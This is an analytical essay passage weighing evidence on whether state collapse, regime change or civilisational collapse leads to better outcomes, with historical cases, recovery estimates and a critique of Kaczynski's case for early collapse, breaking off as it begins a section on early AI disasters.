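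If the French reforms did help, a foreign army and its administrators deserve the credit. To survive, the reforms also needed support from people in power. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers came back after 1815 and tried to undo them. In the Rhineland, the new local elites successfully fought to keep the French legal codes.

### Why a modern collapse might not help its survivors

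The Black Death raised wages because most people farmed and land was scarce. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula for how much a fall in population raises income per head by leaving more land and natural resources for each survivor. If labour and equipment can replace land fairly easily, it comes to:

income after / income before = (1 − s + s√(N₀/N₁))²

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of land and natural resources, and N₀ and N₁ are the population before and after. If 40 per cent of people die, N₀/N₁ is 1.67. With s at 0.75, as it might have been in a medieval economy, the survivors' average income rises by nearly 50 per cent. In a rich modern country s is far smaller. If it is 0.05, the same proportion of deaths raises average income by about 3 per cent.

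Even 3 per cent is too hopeful, because the formula leaves out the specialisation people lose when markets shrink. A town of 5,000 can't keep even one heart surgeon in work, while a city of a million can keep several. Medieval Europe had less specialisation to lose, but the loss still had an effect. English output per head rose more slowly than wages after the plague, and economic historians attribute this partly to the damage to trade.

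The bigger difference is how much people depend on strangers to stay alive. A ploughman who survived the plague knew how to grow food and could do it without imported parts. In a rich country, only a few workers in a hundred farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and machinery that other people make. Tap water depends on electric pumps, and people with type 1 diabetes can die within days without insulin. Egypt, which relied on irrigation works, is therefore a better guide to such a society than England, with its empty fields.

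Kemp agrees that the old pattern is unlikely to repeat. He points out that past collapses were regional and that most people could go back to growing or gathering their own food. Now most people are specialists who depend on global infrastructure, and a collapse could involve nuclear weapons. He wants to make Goliaths less dominating while they are still standing, through citizens' assemblies and limits on personal wealth, both of which need a working state.

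## What has usually filled a power vacuum?

When a ruling authority disappears, people who were already organised and armed usually replace it. In some of the cases where breakdown helped, an occupying army with plans for reform took over. Political scientists who have compared many countries find that such good outcomes are uncommon.

### When a dictatorship falls

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, traces the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. The paper counts a change of regime whenever power passes to a different ruling group, so the clerics who replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979 are a new regime, although Iran was not a democracy before or after.

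How a regime ended made a large difference to what replaced it. Geddes and colleagues call an ending coerced if it came through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or a foreign invasion, and uncoerced if the rulers lost an election or changed the rules themselves. Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones. Democracy was least likely to follow dictatorships built around one man, which tend to leave no working institutions behind. The odds have improved since the Cold War, and since 1990 about half of these personal dictatorships have given way to democracy. A new autocracy can be milder than the old one, so the figures don't show how often people ended up worse off.

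The closest case to a general collapse in this research is what the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call a social revolution, in which a mass movement overthrows the government by force, the state falls apart, and the winners set out to remake society. Levitsky and Way count twenty autocracies since 1900 that began this way, including those of Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. Of these, 71 per cent lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of other autocracies.

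They attribute this to the war that usually follows, because trying to remake a society makes powerful enemies at home and abroad. Some new regimes lose the war, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. Those that survive have a united leadership and a loyal army, and have destroyed the organisations that could have opposed them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes collapse will clear the way for something better, because the same clearing removes whatever might have restrained the new rulers.

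Levitsky and Way drew their twenty cases from a list of autocracies, so their figures can't show how often a revolution leads to democracy. But they argue that no liberal democracy could use the force needed to take property and status from so many people at once. They also accept that a revolution may help democracy much later, by destroying a class that stood in its way.

Unarmed movements have a better record. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers 628 campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence between 1900 and 2019, updating a count Chenoweth began with Maria Stephan. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. Countries that had nonviolent campaigns were also more likely to become lasting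 democracies than countries that had civil wars.

Chenoweth thinks unarmed movements do better because they are larger and more varied, which gives them more ways to win over soldiers, employers and officials. In Serbia in 2000, for example, the security forces refused to fire on demonstrators. A movement that wins this way takes over a state whose army and ministries still exist, which is almost the opposite of a collapse.

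Since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns have succeeded, and only 8 per cent of violent ones. Governments have learned to infiltrate and divide their opponents, but Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. Recent movements also rely too much on demonstrations and neglect strikes. Movements that can hold large demonstrations but can't organise strikes will probably also struggle to run a country.

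### Regime change from abroad

An invading army can fill the vacuum itself, as the Americans did in Japan. Downes and Monten, in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, looked at every twentieth-century case in which one state removed another's leader. On average, the targets became little more democratic than similar states that nobody had invaded. Interventions by democracies did no better than those by dictatorships.

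The worst results came when the intervening state removed the leader and left the rest of the regime in place. Holding elections and building new institutions helped only under favorable conditions, which Monten and Downes list in *Forced to Be Free?* as a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some earlier experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan had industrial economies and little ethnic division. The states that look easiest to overthrow are usually poor and weak, and such states are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

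The political scientist Mark Peceny thinks the choice of cases may have made the record look worse than it is. In *Article Review 26* (2014), he notes that Downes and Monten leave out foreign interventions that helped settle civil wars, as in Bosnia, and American pressure on allies such as El Salvador. Some of those countries became more democratic. But Downes and Monten also leave out failed attempts to overthrow a government, so a wider definition would add failures as well as successes.

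Civil war is the more immediate danger. According to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, more than 40 per cent of states have a civil war within ten years of regime change imposed from abroad. Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2023) examined two centuries of cases and concluded that such interventions make both civil war and the violent removal of the next leader more likely.

### Crises in working democracies

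People who want "the system" to fail are more likely to be picturing a financial crash or a political emergency than an invasion. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, the far right's vote rose by about a third on average, which would take a party from 9 per cent to 12. The far left gained much less. Street protests more than doubled, governments lost seats, and parliaments split into more parties.

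Ordinary recessions did not have the same effect. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters blame somebody for a banking crisis and resent the rescue of the banks. Most of the effects had faded ten years later, which is reassuring about democracy but discouraging for anyone who hopes a crash will change politics permanently. Socialists who welcome a crash are expecting to benefit from it despite this record.

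Emergencies also give more power to people who already have some. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the estimate at 75 per cent. If the risk in a normal year were 2 per cent, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

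Turkey was one of the bad cases. The 2016 coup there failed, so President Erdoğan still had the police, the courts and a list of enemies. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes how he used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and close 1,500 civil groups.

### The German Communists' bet on Hitler

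In October 1931 Hermann Remmele, one of the three leaders of the German Communist Party, told the Reichstag that if the Nazis took power, the working class would unite and make a clean sweep of everything. He said the party was not afraid of the Nazis, who would "shoot their bolt quicker than any other government". The party printed the speech in immense numbers and attached a membership form.

This account comes from a hostile source, the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky. His *Stalinist Zig-zags on the Question of the “United Front”* (1932) acknowledges that the party had since changed its line and wanted to fight fascism immediately, though he saw no sign of it doing so. He thought Remmele had misunderstood how people behave, because workers too passive to keep Hitler out would not suddenly find the strength to remove him. Italian workers had not removed Mussolini.

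The Communists were well organised and had nearly six million voters in November 1932, but they would not share the leadership of the resistance. *Die verkannte Niederlage der KPD und Komintern* (Kinner, 2003) describes party instructions to seek unity with Social Democratic workers, followed at once by instructions to present the Communists as the only anti-fascist party. The Nazis had several hundred thousand storm troopers, and from January 1933 they also controlled the government.

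The Communist International (1933), which directed the German Communists from Moscow, wrote in a resolution that spring that real power in Germany lay with the storm troopers, the Steel Helmet veterans' league, the police and army officers. It nevertheless argued that an open dictatorship, by destroying the workers' faith in democracy and freeing them from the Social Democrats, "accelerates the rate of Germany's development towards proletarian revolution". This was an unusually plain statement of the argument that collapse clears the way for something better, and events soon refuted it.

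The storm troopers were by then acting as an auxiliary police force. The Communists still won 12 per cent of the vote in March, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-fascist KPD Election Campaign Flyer (1933)*, but arrests after the Reichstag fire had destroyed their organisation. The same archive's *German Communist Party (KDP) Functionaries Wanted by the German Criminal Police (1933)* puts the number of political opponents arrested that year at 100,000 or more. Daycock, a historian of the two parties, writes that the Communists discovered in 1933 that Hitler's rise did more than replace one "bourgeois" government with another. Remmele escaped to Moscow, where Stalin's police shot him in 1939.

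Two of the men on the wanted poster, Walter Ulbricht and Wilhelm Pieck, did eventually become leaders of East Germany, after a world war and because the Soviet army had occupied the territory. Germany had no power vacuum in 1933. The ministries, courts and police kept working and served Hitler, so the survival of institutions doesn't guarantee a good outcome either.

### Iraq after 2003

American troops took Baghdad in April 2003 and did little to stop the looting that followed. Crowds stripped most of the city's ministries of their furniture, files and wiring. In May the occupation authority under Paul Bremer banned senior members of the ruling Baath party from public employment, and a week later it dissolved the army.

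The purge removed tens of thousands of people from their jobs, including many teachers who had joined the party because promotion depended on it. The second order left close to 400,000 soldiers without work in a country full of unguarded weapons. As Bremer's defenders point out, the army had already dissolved itself, since most of the conscripts had gone home. But American planners had intended to call units back and pay them, and many officers were waiting to hear from the Americans. A few weeks later, after protests, the occupiers started paying former soldiers but gave them nothing to do.

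Some Iraqis were ready to take power when the Baathist government fell. Two Kurdish parties had governed the north since the early 1990s and had their own troops. Shia parties returned from exile in Iran with a trained militia, and the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr inherited a network of mosques and charities in the poor districts of Baghdad. Liberal exiles had friends in Washington but few followers in Iraq. Most Sunni Arabs had no party to represent them once the Baath was banned, and insurgents recruited among them, including among the dismissed officers, some of whom later held senior positions in Islamic State.

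Baghdad also had electricity for only part of the day, and where the police were absent, residents turned to whichever militia could protect their street. Armed groups gain support this way even from people who dislike their ideas, because those people need protection immediately and can't wait for a better government to form.

Downes and Monten conservatively estimate that more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the first decade after the 2003 invasion. By Freedom House's ratings, Iraq was barely more democratic at the end of that decade than under Saddam Hussein. It has continued to hold contested elections, which he never allowed, but armed militias still have seats in parliament.

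### Libya after 2011

Muammar Gaddafi kept Libya's institutions weak, including its regular army, because a strong army might have overthrown him. When rebels backed by NATO aircraft killed him in October 2011, the armed groups left in the country were mostly brigades that individual towns had raised during the war.

Libya still had reasons for hope. It had oil money and a small population, and in July 2012 it held a reasonably free election in which a relatively liberal alliance won the most party seats. But the new government had no force of its own, so it put the brigades on the public payroll. Far more men then registered as fighters than had ever fought. The state did not command the groups it was paying, and the pay gave them good reason not to disband.

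In Libya in 2013, gunmen surrounded ministries while parliament debated a law to bar Gaddafi-era officials from office. Parliament passed the law, which excluded many people who knew how to run a ministry, including some who had joined the revolt early. Other armed groups blockaded the oil ports. By the summer of 2014 the country had two rival governments and a civil war. The fighting largely stopped in 2020, but Libya remained divided.

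The damage from neglected maintenance can take years to appear. In 1998, engineers reported cracks in two dams above the city of Derna. A contractor finally began repairs shortly before the uprising and left when it started. In September 2023, a storm broke both dams, and the flood killed thousands of people.

### Russia in the 1990s

Russia kept a president, an army and a central bank when the Soviet Union ended in December 1991, so its power vacuum was only partial. It lost the party that had coordinated the economy, and output fell by roughly 40 per cent over the decade. Many factory managers became the owners of the factories they already controlled. In 1995 a few well-connected bankers acquired large stakes in oil and metal companies very cheaply in return for lending the government money. The courts could not reliably enforce contracts, so businesses paid criminal gangs or firms of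 former security officers to do it.

Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Researchers estimate that the country had 2.5 to 3 million extra adult deaths between 1992 and 2001, although it was at peace apart from the war in Chechnya. Most were working-age men who died from heart disease, accidents, violence and alcohol poisoning.

Researchers still dispute what caused the rise in deaths after communism collapsed. In 2009 the public-health researchers David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed rapid mass privatisation, which they linked to a rise of about 13 per cent in working-age men's death rates across the post-communist countries. Privatised Soviet factories had often provided their workers' clinics and housing, so people who lost their jobs could lose these too. The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that modest changes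 to the method removed the link. The Czech Republic also fits the explanation poorly, because it privatised quickly and its people began to live longer. Stuckler and colleagues had found no link in countries where many people belonged to clubs, churches or unions, which might explain the Czech result.

Others blame the deaths mainly on alcohol. Mikhail Gorbachev restricted alcohol from 1985, and deaths fell sharply. Deaths rose again when the campaign lapsed, and the restrictions had probably only delayed the deaths of some men who died in the early 1990s. These delayed deaths would make the end of communism look more damaging than it was. But vodka became much cheaper relative to food after 1991, partly because the state gave up its monopoly and could no longer control sales. Alcohol was therefore probably the main immediate cause, while the breakdown of the state helps explain why so much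 of it was available.

Russians who had hoped for democracy in 1991 got contested elections for some years. In 2000 Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, became president. The KGB was one of the Soviet organisations whose members had kept their ties to one another throughout this period.

### Where the handover worked

Portugal shows that a coup can lead to democracy. On 25 April 1974, junior officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew a four-decade-old dictatorship with very little bloodshed. Over the next eighteen months, governments fell repeatedly, farm workers occupied estates and the state took over the banks.

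Portugal's Communists were the best-organised party at the start, after decades underground, and they had allies among the officers, but their organisation was not enough to win them power. The officers held an election within a year, as they had promised. More than 90 per cent of voters took part, and the Communists won about 12 per cent of the vote to the Socialists' 38. When left-wing soldiers rebelled in November 1975, moderate officers defeated them. The army had come close to splitting, but it held together under people who accepted the election result. The civil service kept paying pensions throughout.

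In Angola, Portugal's largest colony, the same revolution created a real vacuum. The Portuguese administration left in 1975, along with most of the settlers who had run the businesses and technical services. Three armed independence movements then fought over the country with foreign help. The war continued on and off until 2002 and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Power changed hands even more smoothly in much of central Europe in 1989. Poland's trade union Solidarity had gained about ten million members before the government banned it in 1981, and it survived underground. In early 1989 Communist ministers negotiated with its leaders over a partly free election, which Solidarity won overwhelmingly. In Czechoslovakia the existing parliament, still full of Communists, elected the dissident Václav Havel as president. Most judges, tax officials and power-station engineers stayed at work,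 and new governments could later remove secret police informers without dismissing everyone who had served the old regime.

People still suffered from the change. Polish output fell by more than a tenth and unemployment rose from almost nothing to over 10 per cent. But the new governments could pay benefits, and the prospect of joining the European Union gave politicians a reason to keep to the rules. Elsewhere the end of communism went less well. Geddes and colleagues calculate that 61 per cent of the old and new states in the communist world became democracies after the old regime fell, while countries such as Belarus and Uzbekistan got new autocracies. In Yugoslavia, politicians with armies fought over the borders.

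### Syria, Bangladesh and Nepal

Three governments that fell more recently left very different amounts of the state intact. In Syria, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham had spent years running the province of Idlib, with its own ministries and army. When Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the group moved that administration to Damascus, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president for a five-year transition. His government dissolved Assad's army and police, much as Bremer had dissolved Iraq's.

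In March 2025 gunmen loyal to Assad attacked the new security forces on Syria's coast. Fighters on the government's side then massacred civilians from the Alawite minority, to which Assad belongs. United Nations investigators put the death toll at about 1,400. Hundreds more people died in fighting around the Druze city of Suwayda that July. In early 2026 the government took most of the north-east from Kurdish-led forces, who agreed to merge with its army. Many Syrians are surely better off than they were under Assad, since more than a million refugees have come home and the prisons where his men tortured people have been opened. But the new ruler is the head of the strongest armed group, and Syrians have not had the chance to vote him out.

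In Bangladesh, student protests drove out Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, after her security forces had killed hundreds of people. The police abandoned many of their stations for days, and students directed traffic. The army stayed united, declined to save Hasina and helped to install an interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, Hasina's old rival, which had branches all over the country, won the February 2026 election, from which her party was barred. The party the student leaders founded won only a handful of seats.

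Nepal's vacuum was the shortest. In September 2025 police shot young people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day crowds burned parliament and the Supreme Court, and the prime minister resigned. The army took control of the streets that night, and within three days a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, was heading a caretaker government that promised elections. A party founded in 2022 won the election in March 2026. Newcomers can therefore win if someone keeps order long enough to hold a vote and then accepts the result. It is too early to know whether either country will be better governed.

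### Would these countries have failed anyway?

States that collapse are often failing already, so some of what follows would have happened without the collapse. Iraq had been through two wars and twelve years of sanctions before the invasion. The dams at Derna were already cracked when Gaddafi was firmly in power. Lührmann and Rooney likewise compare a state of emergency to a fever, since it may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as make it worse.

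This problem could, in principle, account for the whole of the gap between coerced and uncoerced breakdowns. Imagine 100 dictatorships, 50 with solid institutions and 50 with hollow ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the solid ones become democracies and only 12 per cent of the hollow ones, however the dictator leaves. If 45 of the solid regimes negotiate their exit, while rebels or soldiers force out 45 of the hollow ones, then:

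- negotiated exits leading to democracy = (45 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.12) / 50 = 73 per cent
- forced exits leading to democracy = (5 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.12) / 50 = 19 per cent

These are close to the real figures, although force makes no difference in the example. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for such differences. They also found that military juntas tend to negotiate, while personal dictators, who are more likely to face prison or death after losing power, stay in power until somebody removes them.

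Researchers can reduce the problem by matching, or comparing each country with others that were similar beforehand. Downes and Monten did this for foreign interventions. Peceny explains that efforts to build new institutions appeared to help democracy strongly when Downes and Monten compared all 6,618 observations, but the evidence became much weaker when they compared only similar states. The apparent successes had come partly from choosing favourable countries. Matching can't account for differences that nobody has measured, such as how much people trust one another.

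The individual cases help a little, because some of the harm followed from particular decisions. In Iraq, hundreds of thousands of soldiers lost their jobs in one week in May 2003, which the country's sanctions and wars don't explain. Libya's brigades grew after the war because the government paid them. Other harm, such as much of Russia's drinking, had begun long before the Soviet Union collapsed.

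The states that collapse tend to be hollow already, which makes it harder to say how much damage the collapse itself causes but does not make collapse more attractive. Someone deciding whether to bring down a hollow state should expect the usual outcome for such states. The countries with the best prospects after a collapse tend to be fairly rich and to have functioning courts, disciplined armies and some experience of elections, and reform also has the best chance in these countries.

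## Could civilisation recover from a collapse, and would it be any better?

Iraq and Libya broke down while the rest of the world still functioned. Other countries sold them food and medicine, bought their oil and took in their refugees. After a worldwide collapse, the survivors would have to rebuild without outside help. If they died out, or stayed poor or oppressed permanently, the collapse would not have led to anything better.

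An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) describes four kinds. Humanity could die out. It could stagnate and never develop the most advanced technology possible. It could develop that technology but end up in an irreparably bad state. Or it could develop the technology, reach a good state and later ruin it. A collapse would lead to stagnation if people never rebuilt, or if they kept rebuilding and collapsing again.

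Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the second also destroys a future that could last a billion years. His reasoning assumes that the surviving 1 per cent would recover.

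The philosopher Toby Ord thinks civilisation would probably recover. In *The Precipice* (2020) he points out that civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and that European civilisation survived the Black Death. But history offers no real test. According to A Happier World, a video channel that summarised William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), no known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population.

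### Would anyone survive?

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered three disasters and estimated how likely a collapse would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She estimated that the smallest population that could safely repopulate the world was 100 to 1,000 people.

| Disaster | Share killed at first | Survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that leaves infrastructure intact | 50% | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
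| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| A worse nuclear winter plus biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Rodriguez's optimism rests partly on a calculation. If 8 million survivors live in 800 separate groups, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. As she acknowledges, this assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that harvests fail everywhere and everyone starves, the risk of extinction is at least 5 per cent, however many groups there are.

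She calls the work a first step and says she spent only an hour or two on whether survivors of the pandemic would destroy one another. The conclusion that somebody would survive looks fairly safe for the milder disasters but is much less safe for the worst one.

Survival of the species is also a low standard. Rodriguez doubts that the pandemic would bring down civilisation everywhere. If it did, her best guess is that the number of survivors would fall from 4 billion to between 10 million and 100 million as they fought over the remaining food. Even at the top of that range, 39 out of every 40 pandemic survivors would die. Her figures are rough, and elsewhere she allows that a few billion might live.

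### Books, fuel and climate

Survivors would have crops, scrap metal and books that the first farmers lacked. In a separate draft on recovery, Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Many of those libraries must be in wetter areas, but a few hundred surviving ones would be enough to preserve the germ theory of disease. Some of the medicine that follows from it is simple. Boiling water prevents infections, and a mixture of sugar, salt and clean water keeps people with severe diarrhoea alive.

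Skills are harder to preserve than facts. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete for well over a thousand years after Rome fell, even though they could still see it in the Pantheon. Skills also tend to decay in small populations, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up the loss.

Modern goods depend on many such skills at once. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself. According to Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, the toaster worked for thirty seconds, even though Thwaites had a functioning civilisation around him.

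Survivors would also need heat to make metal, glass and cement, and most of that heat now comes from fossil fuels. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology, was asked whether a society could industrialise without them. He answers "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." He suggests burning wood for heat and using renewable energy for electricity. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*, highlights Dartnell's example of Brazil, where ironworks use charcoal. Dartnell thinks this approach could support only a fairly small population, which is a problem if a small population also loses its skills.

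Researchers disagree about how much the missing fuel would matter. MacAskill gives the need to preserve surface coal for a recovery as another reason to stop burning it. Ord thinks recovery has become easier, since survivors could reopen abandoned mines and reforge old railings instead of smelting ore. Rodriguez notes that one open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. That is good evidence about a collapse in the near future, but weak evidence about one after another century of mining.

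Climate may be a bigger obstacle. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill's view that even seven to ten degrees of warming, though terrible for poor tropical countries, would hardly cause collapse directly. But such warming might still prevent a civilisation that had already collapsed from recovering. People began farming in several separate regions only after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago and the climate became stable. Rodriguez now fears that extreme warming could make farming harder for survivors than it was for the first farmers, and that the heat would last for hundreds of thousands of years. This is the main reason she now thinks permanent stagnation is more likely than she did when she wrote the draft.

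### How long would it take?

Jehn (2024), a researcher on global catastrophes, estimates that getting from hunting and gathering back to modern industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Establishing agriculture would take the first 2,000 years. Developing a complex farming society would take another 2,500, based on how long this took in 23 regions. Industrialisation would take the last 500. China moved most of its workers out of farming in about 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised.

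These are typical times for societies that did advance, in a favourable climate, so they don't show how often societies fail to advance. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the planet remains in reasonable condition, but calls anything beyond that quite uncertain.

Rodriguez is more hopeful. She guesses that a farming society would need about 10,000 years to industrialise if history ran again, and then adjusts the speed for what survivors would inherit:

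- leftover goods, set against scarcer natural resources: 0.5 to 1.5 times as fast
- knowledge from books: 1.1 to 2 times
- faster population growth: 1.1 to 3 times
- surviving institutions and values: 5 to 10 times
- hostility to technology after the disaster: 0.9 to 1 times

Multiplied together, these make recovery 2.7 to 90 times as fast, so it would take roughly 100 to 3,700 years. In a pessimistic version, where the industrial revolution was a great stroke of luck, she starts from 90,000 years and gets 1,000 to 33,000.

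Most of the speed comes from the institutions and values, a factor she calls very speculative. Without it, the range in the hopeful version becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years, and at the slow end the second industrial revolution takes longer than the first. This is a problem for anyone who wants a collapse to get rid of existing institutions, because the case for a quick recovery depends on keeping them.

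Rodriguez also puts the odds of eventually recovering at 97 to 99.99 per cent. She gets this by comparing her recovery times with the risk that a natural disaster wipes people out first, which she takes to be 1 in 870,000 a year. The calculation assumes that people who avoid extinction will industrialise sooner or later, and leaves out the possibility of another war or a climate that never allows industry. She published the draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong, so the figure is best read as one researcher's early guess that recovery is likely.

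### Would the new society have better values?

Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely but possible. In a comment on the summary by A Happier World, previewing his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse*, he wrote that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. They could be much worse than today's.

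MacAskill gives a reason to fear that a rebuilt civilisation could be morally worse than ours. He argues that the abolition of slavery may have been a matter of luck. Most large farming societies kept slaves, and hardly anyone before the eighteenth century called for ending slavery everywhere. The British campaign grew out of a small group of Quakers and succeeded although slavery was still profitable. In the 1830s the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending. If that campaign had never formed, slavery might have lasted into the industrial age.

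American history supports him on one point, that industry did not end slavery by itself. At first it made slavery grow. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, largely because of demand for cotton from English mills.

In contrast, the historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that a society's values follow from how it gets its energy. Farming societies need obedient labour, so people come to accept kings, ranks and slavery. Industrial societies need educated workers who can change jobs, so people come to prefer equality and democracy. If Morris is right, a civilisation that industrialised again would probably arrive at similar values, even without a group like the Quakers to campaign for them.

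South Korea and Taiwan fit this theory, since both became democracies in the late 1980s after decades of rapid growth. But both had close ties to the United States and could have copied its politics. Rodriguez describes the same difficulty with the industrial revolution. It happened once, in a world where ideas already spread widely, so nobody can tell how easily it would happen again. Abolition and mass democracy also spread through a connected world, which leaves historians with very few independent cases.

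Even on Morris's theory, values would get worse before they got better. Survivors who went back to farming would live for centuries, perhaps millennia, in societies that accept kings and forced labour, including the early states that Kemp calls Goliaths. They might never get enough energy to move beyond that kind of society. A review of *The Burning Earth* in the London Review of Books cites the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's argument that modern freedoms rest on an ever-growing use of fossil fuels. A society running on charcoal might have to do without some of those freedoms.

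A more hopeful argument is that survivors could learn from other people's mistakes. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Dartnell says that a society which already knows the most useful inventions can skip centuries of trial and error. Perhaps it could also adopt secret ballots and independent courts without having to reinvent them. Separate groups of survivors might try different constitutions, too. But rulers could also use surviving libraries to learn how to run a secret police force, and the people most likely to hold power after a breakdown are those who were already organised and armed.

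A quick recovery is also hard to reconcile with a better society. People may rebuild fairly fast if today's institutions and values survive, but what they rebuild will resemble what they lost. If these don't survive, the new society may be very different, but it will take far longer to arrive, and nobody has a good reason to expect it to be kinder.

Collapse could still be the lesser evil if the world were heading for a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Bostrom mentions a stable global regime that blocks further change as one way humanity could stagnate for good. Someone who wanted a collapse for this reason would need strong evidence that the tyranny was coming and would be permanent, since ordinary dictatorships end.

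### Kaczynski's argument for an early fall

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, did not want industrial civilisation to recover. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23, and he used the threat of more to get his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, into the *Washington Post*. In it he argued that technology takes away people's freedom and their control over their own lives, and that nobody can reform the system because its parts depend on one another. He accepted that a breakdown would cause great suffering, but argued that it would be worse the larger the system grew, so it had better come soon. Some people reason in a similar way about failures of AI.

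He was right that dependence on industry had grown. Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd in 2022, cites figures from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil showing that the world could adequately feed about 890 million people in 1950 and just over 7 billion by 2019. Without artificial fertiliser, perhaps half the world's population would starve. A collapse in 2019 would therefore have killed far more people than one in 1950.

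The harm may not keep growing at the same rate. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, up from a little over 8 billion now. People can also make a later collapse less deadly by storing food and seeds and planning how to grow crops in a nuclear winter. Dartnell thinks such preparations could greatly improve the chance of a rapid recovery.

Kaczynski's argument also compares an early collapse with a later one, when the later one might never happen. Let D₀ be the number of people an early collapse would kill, D₁ the number a later one would kill, and p the chance that the later one happens if nobody causes the early one. An early collapse saves lives only if:

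pD₁ > D₀

Suppose an early collapse kills half of today's population, or about 4.1 billion people. Even if a later collapse would kill all 10.3 billion people alive at the peak, p would have to be above 40 per cent for the early one to save lives overall. If the later collapse would kill half of them, p would have to be above about 80 per cent. This calculation also leaves out what people gain in the meantime. For example, the share of children who die before the age of five has fallen by more than half since Kaczynski published his manifesto.

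The argument is stronger if later technology could make a collapse permanent, for example through engineered diseases that leave no survivors. By Parfit's reasoning, the later disaster would then be enormously worse, so a much smaller p would be enough. But an early collapse would have to prevent that danger, not just postpone it. If survivors industrialised again in 1,000 or 5,000 years, their descendants would face the same technologies, with less coal in the ground.

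Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to destroy factories and burn technical books so that the industrial system could not return. Those books include ones that would teach survivors to prevent infection. He conceded that people might eventually rebuild the system, but thought it useless to worry about events 500 or 1,000 years away.

Rodriguez gives good reasons to think a ban on technology would not last. Every group of survivors would have to reject technology for as long as people existed, although any group that took it up again would gain at once. Anyone enforcing the ban would need weapons and surveillance on a worldwide scale, which require advanced technology. If the ban did hold, the result would be what Bostrom calls an unrecovered collapse.

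## Would an early AI disaster be better than a late one?

Kaczynski wanted industrial society to collapse early because he expected a later collapse to be worse. Few people who worry about AI want society to collapse, but some think a small AI disaster soon would be better than a large one later, for three separate reasons. An early disaster might frighten governments into acting. If a disaster is certain to come, it will do less damage while AI is still weak. And building AI sooner might avoid a sudden leap in its abilities later, when computer chips are more plentiful.

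### The hope for a warning shot

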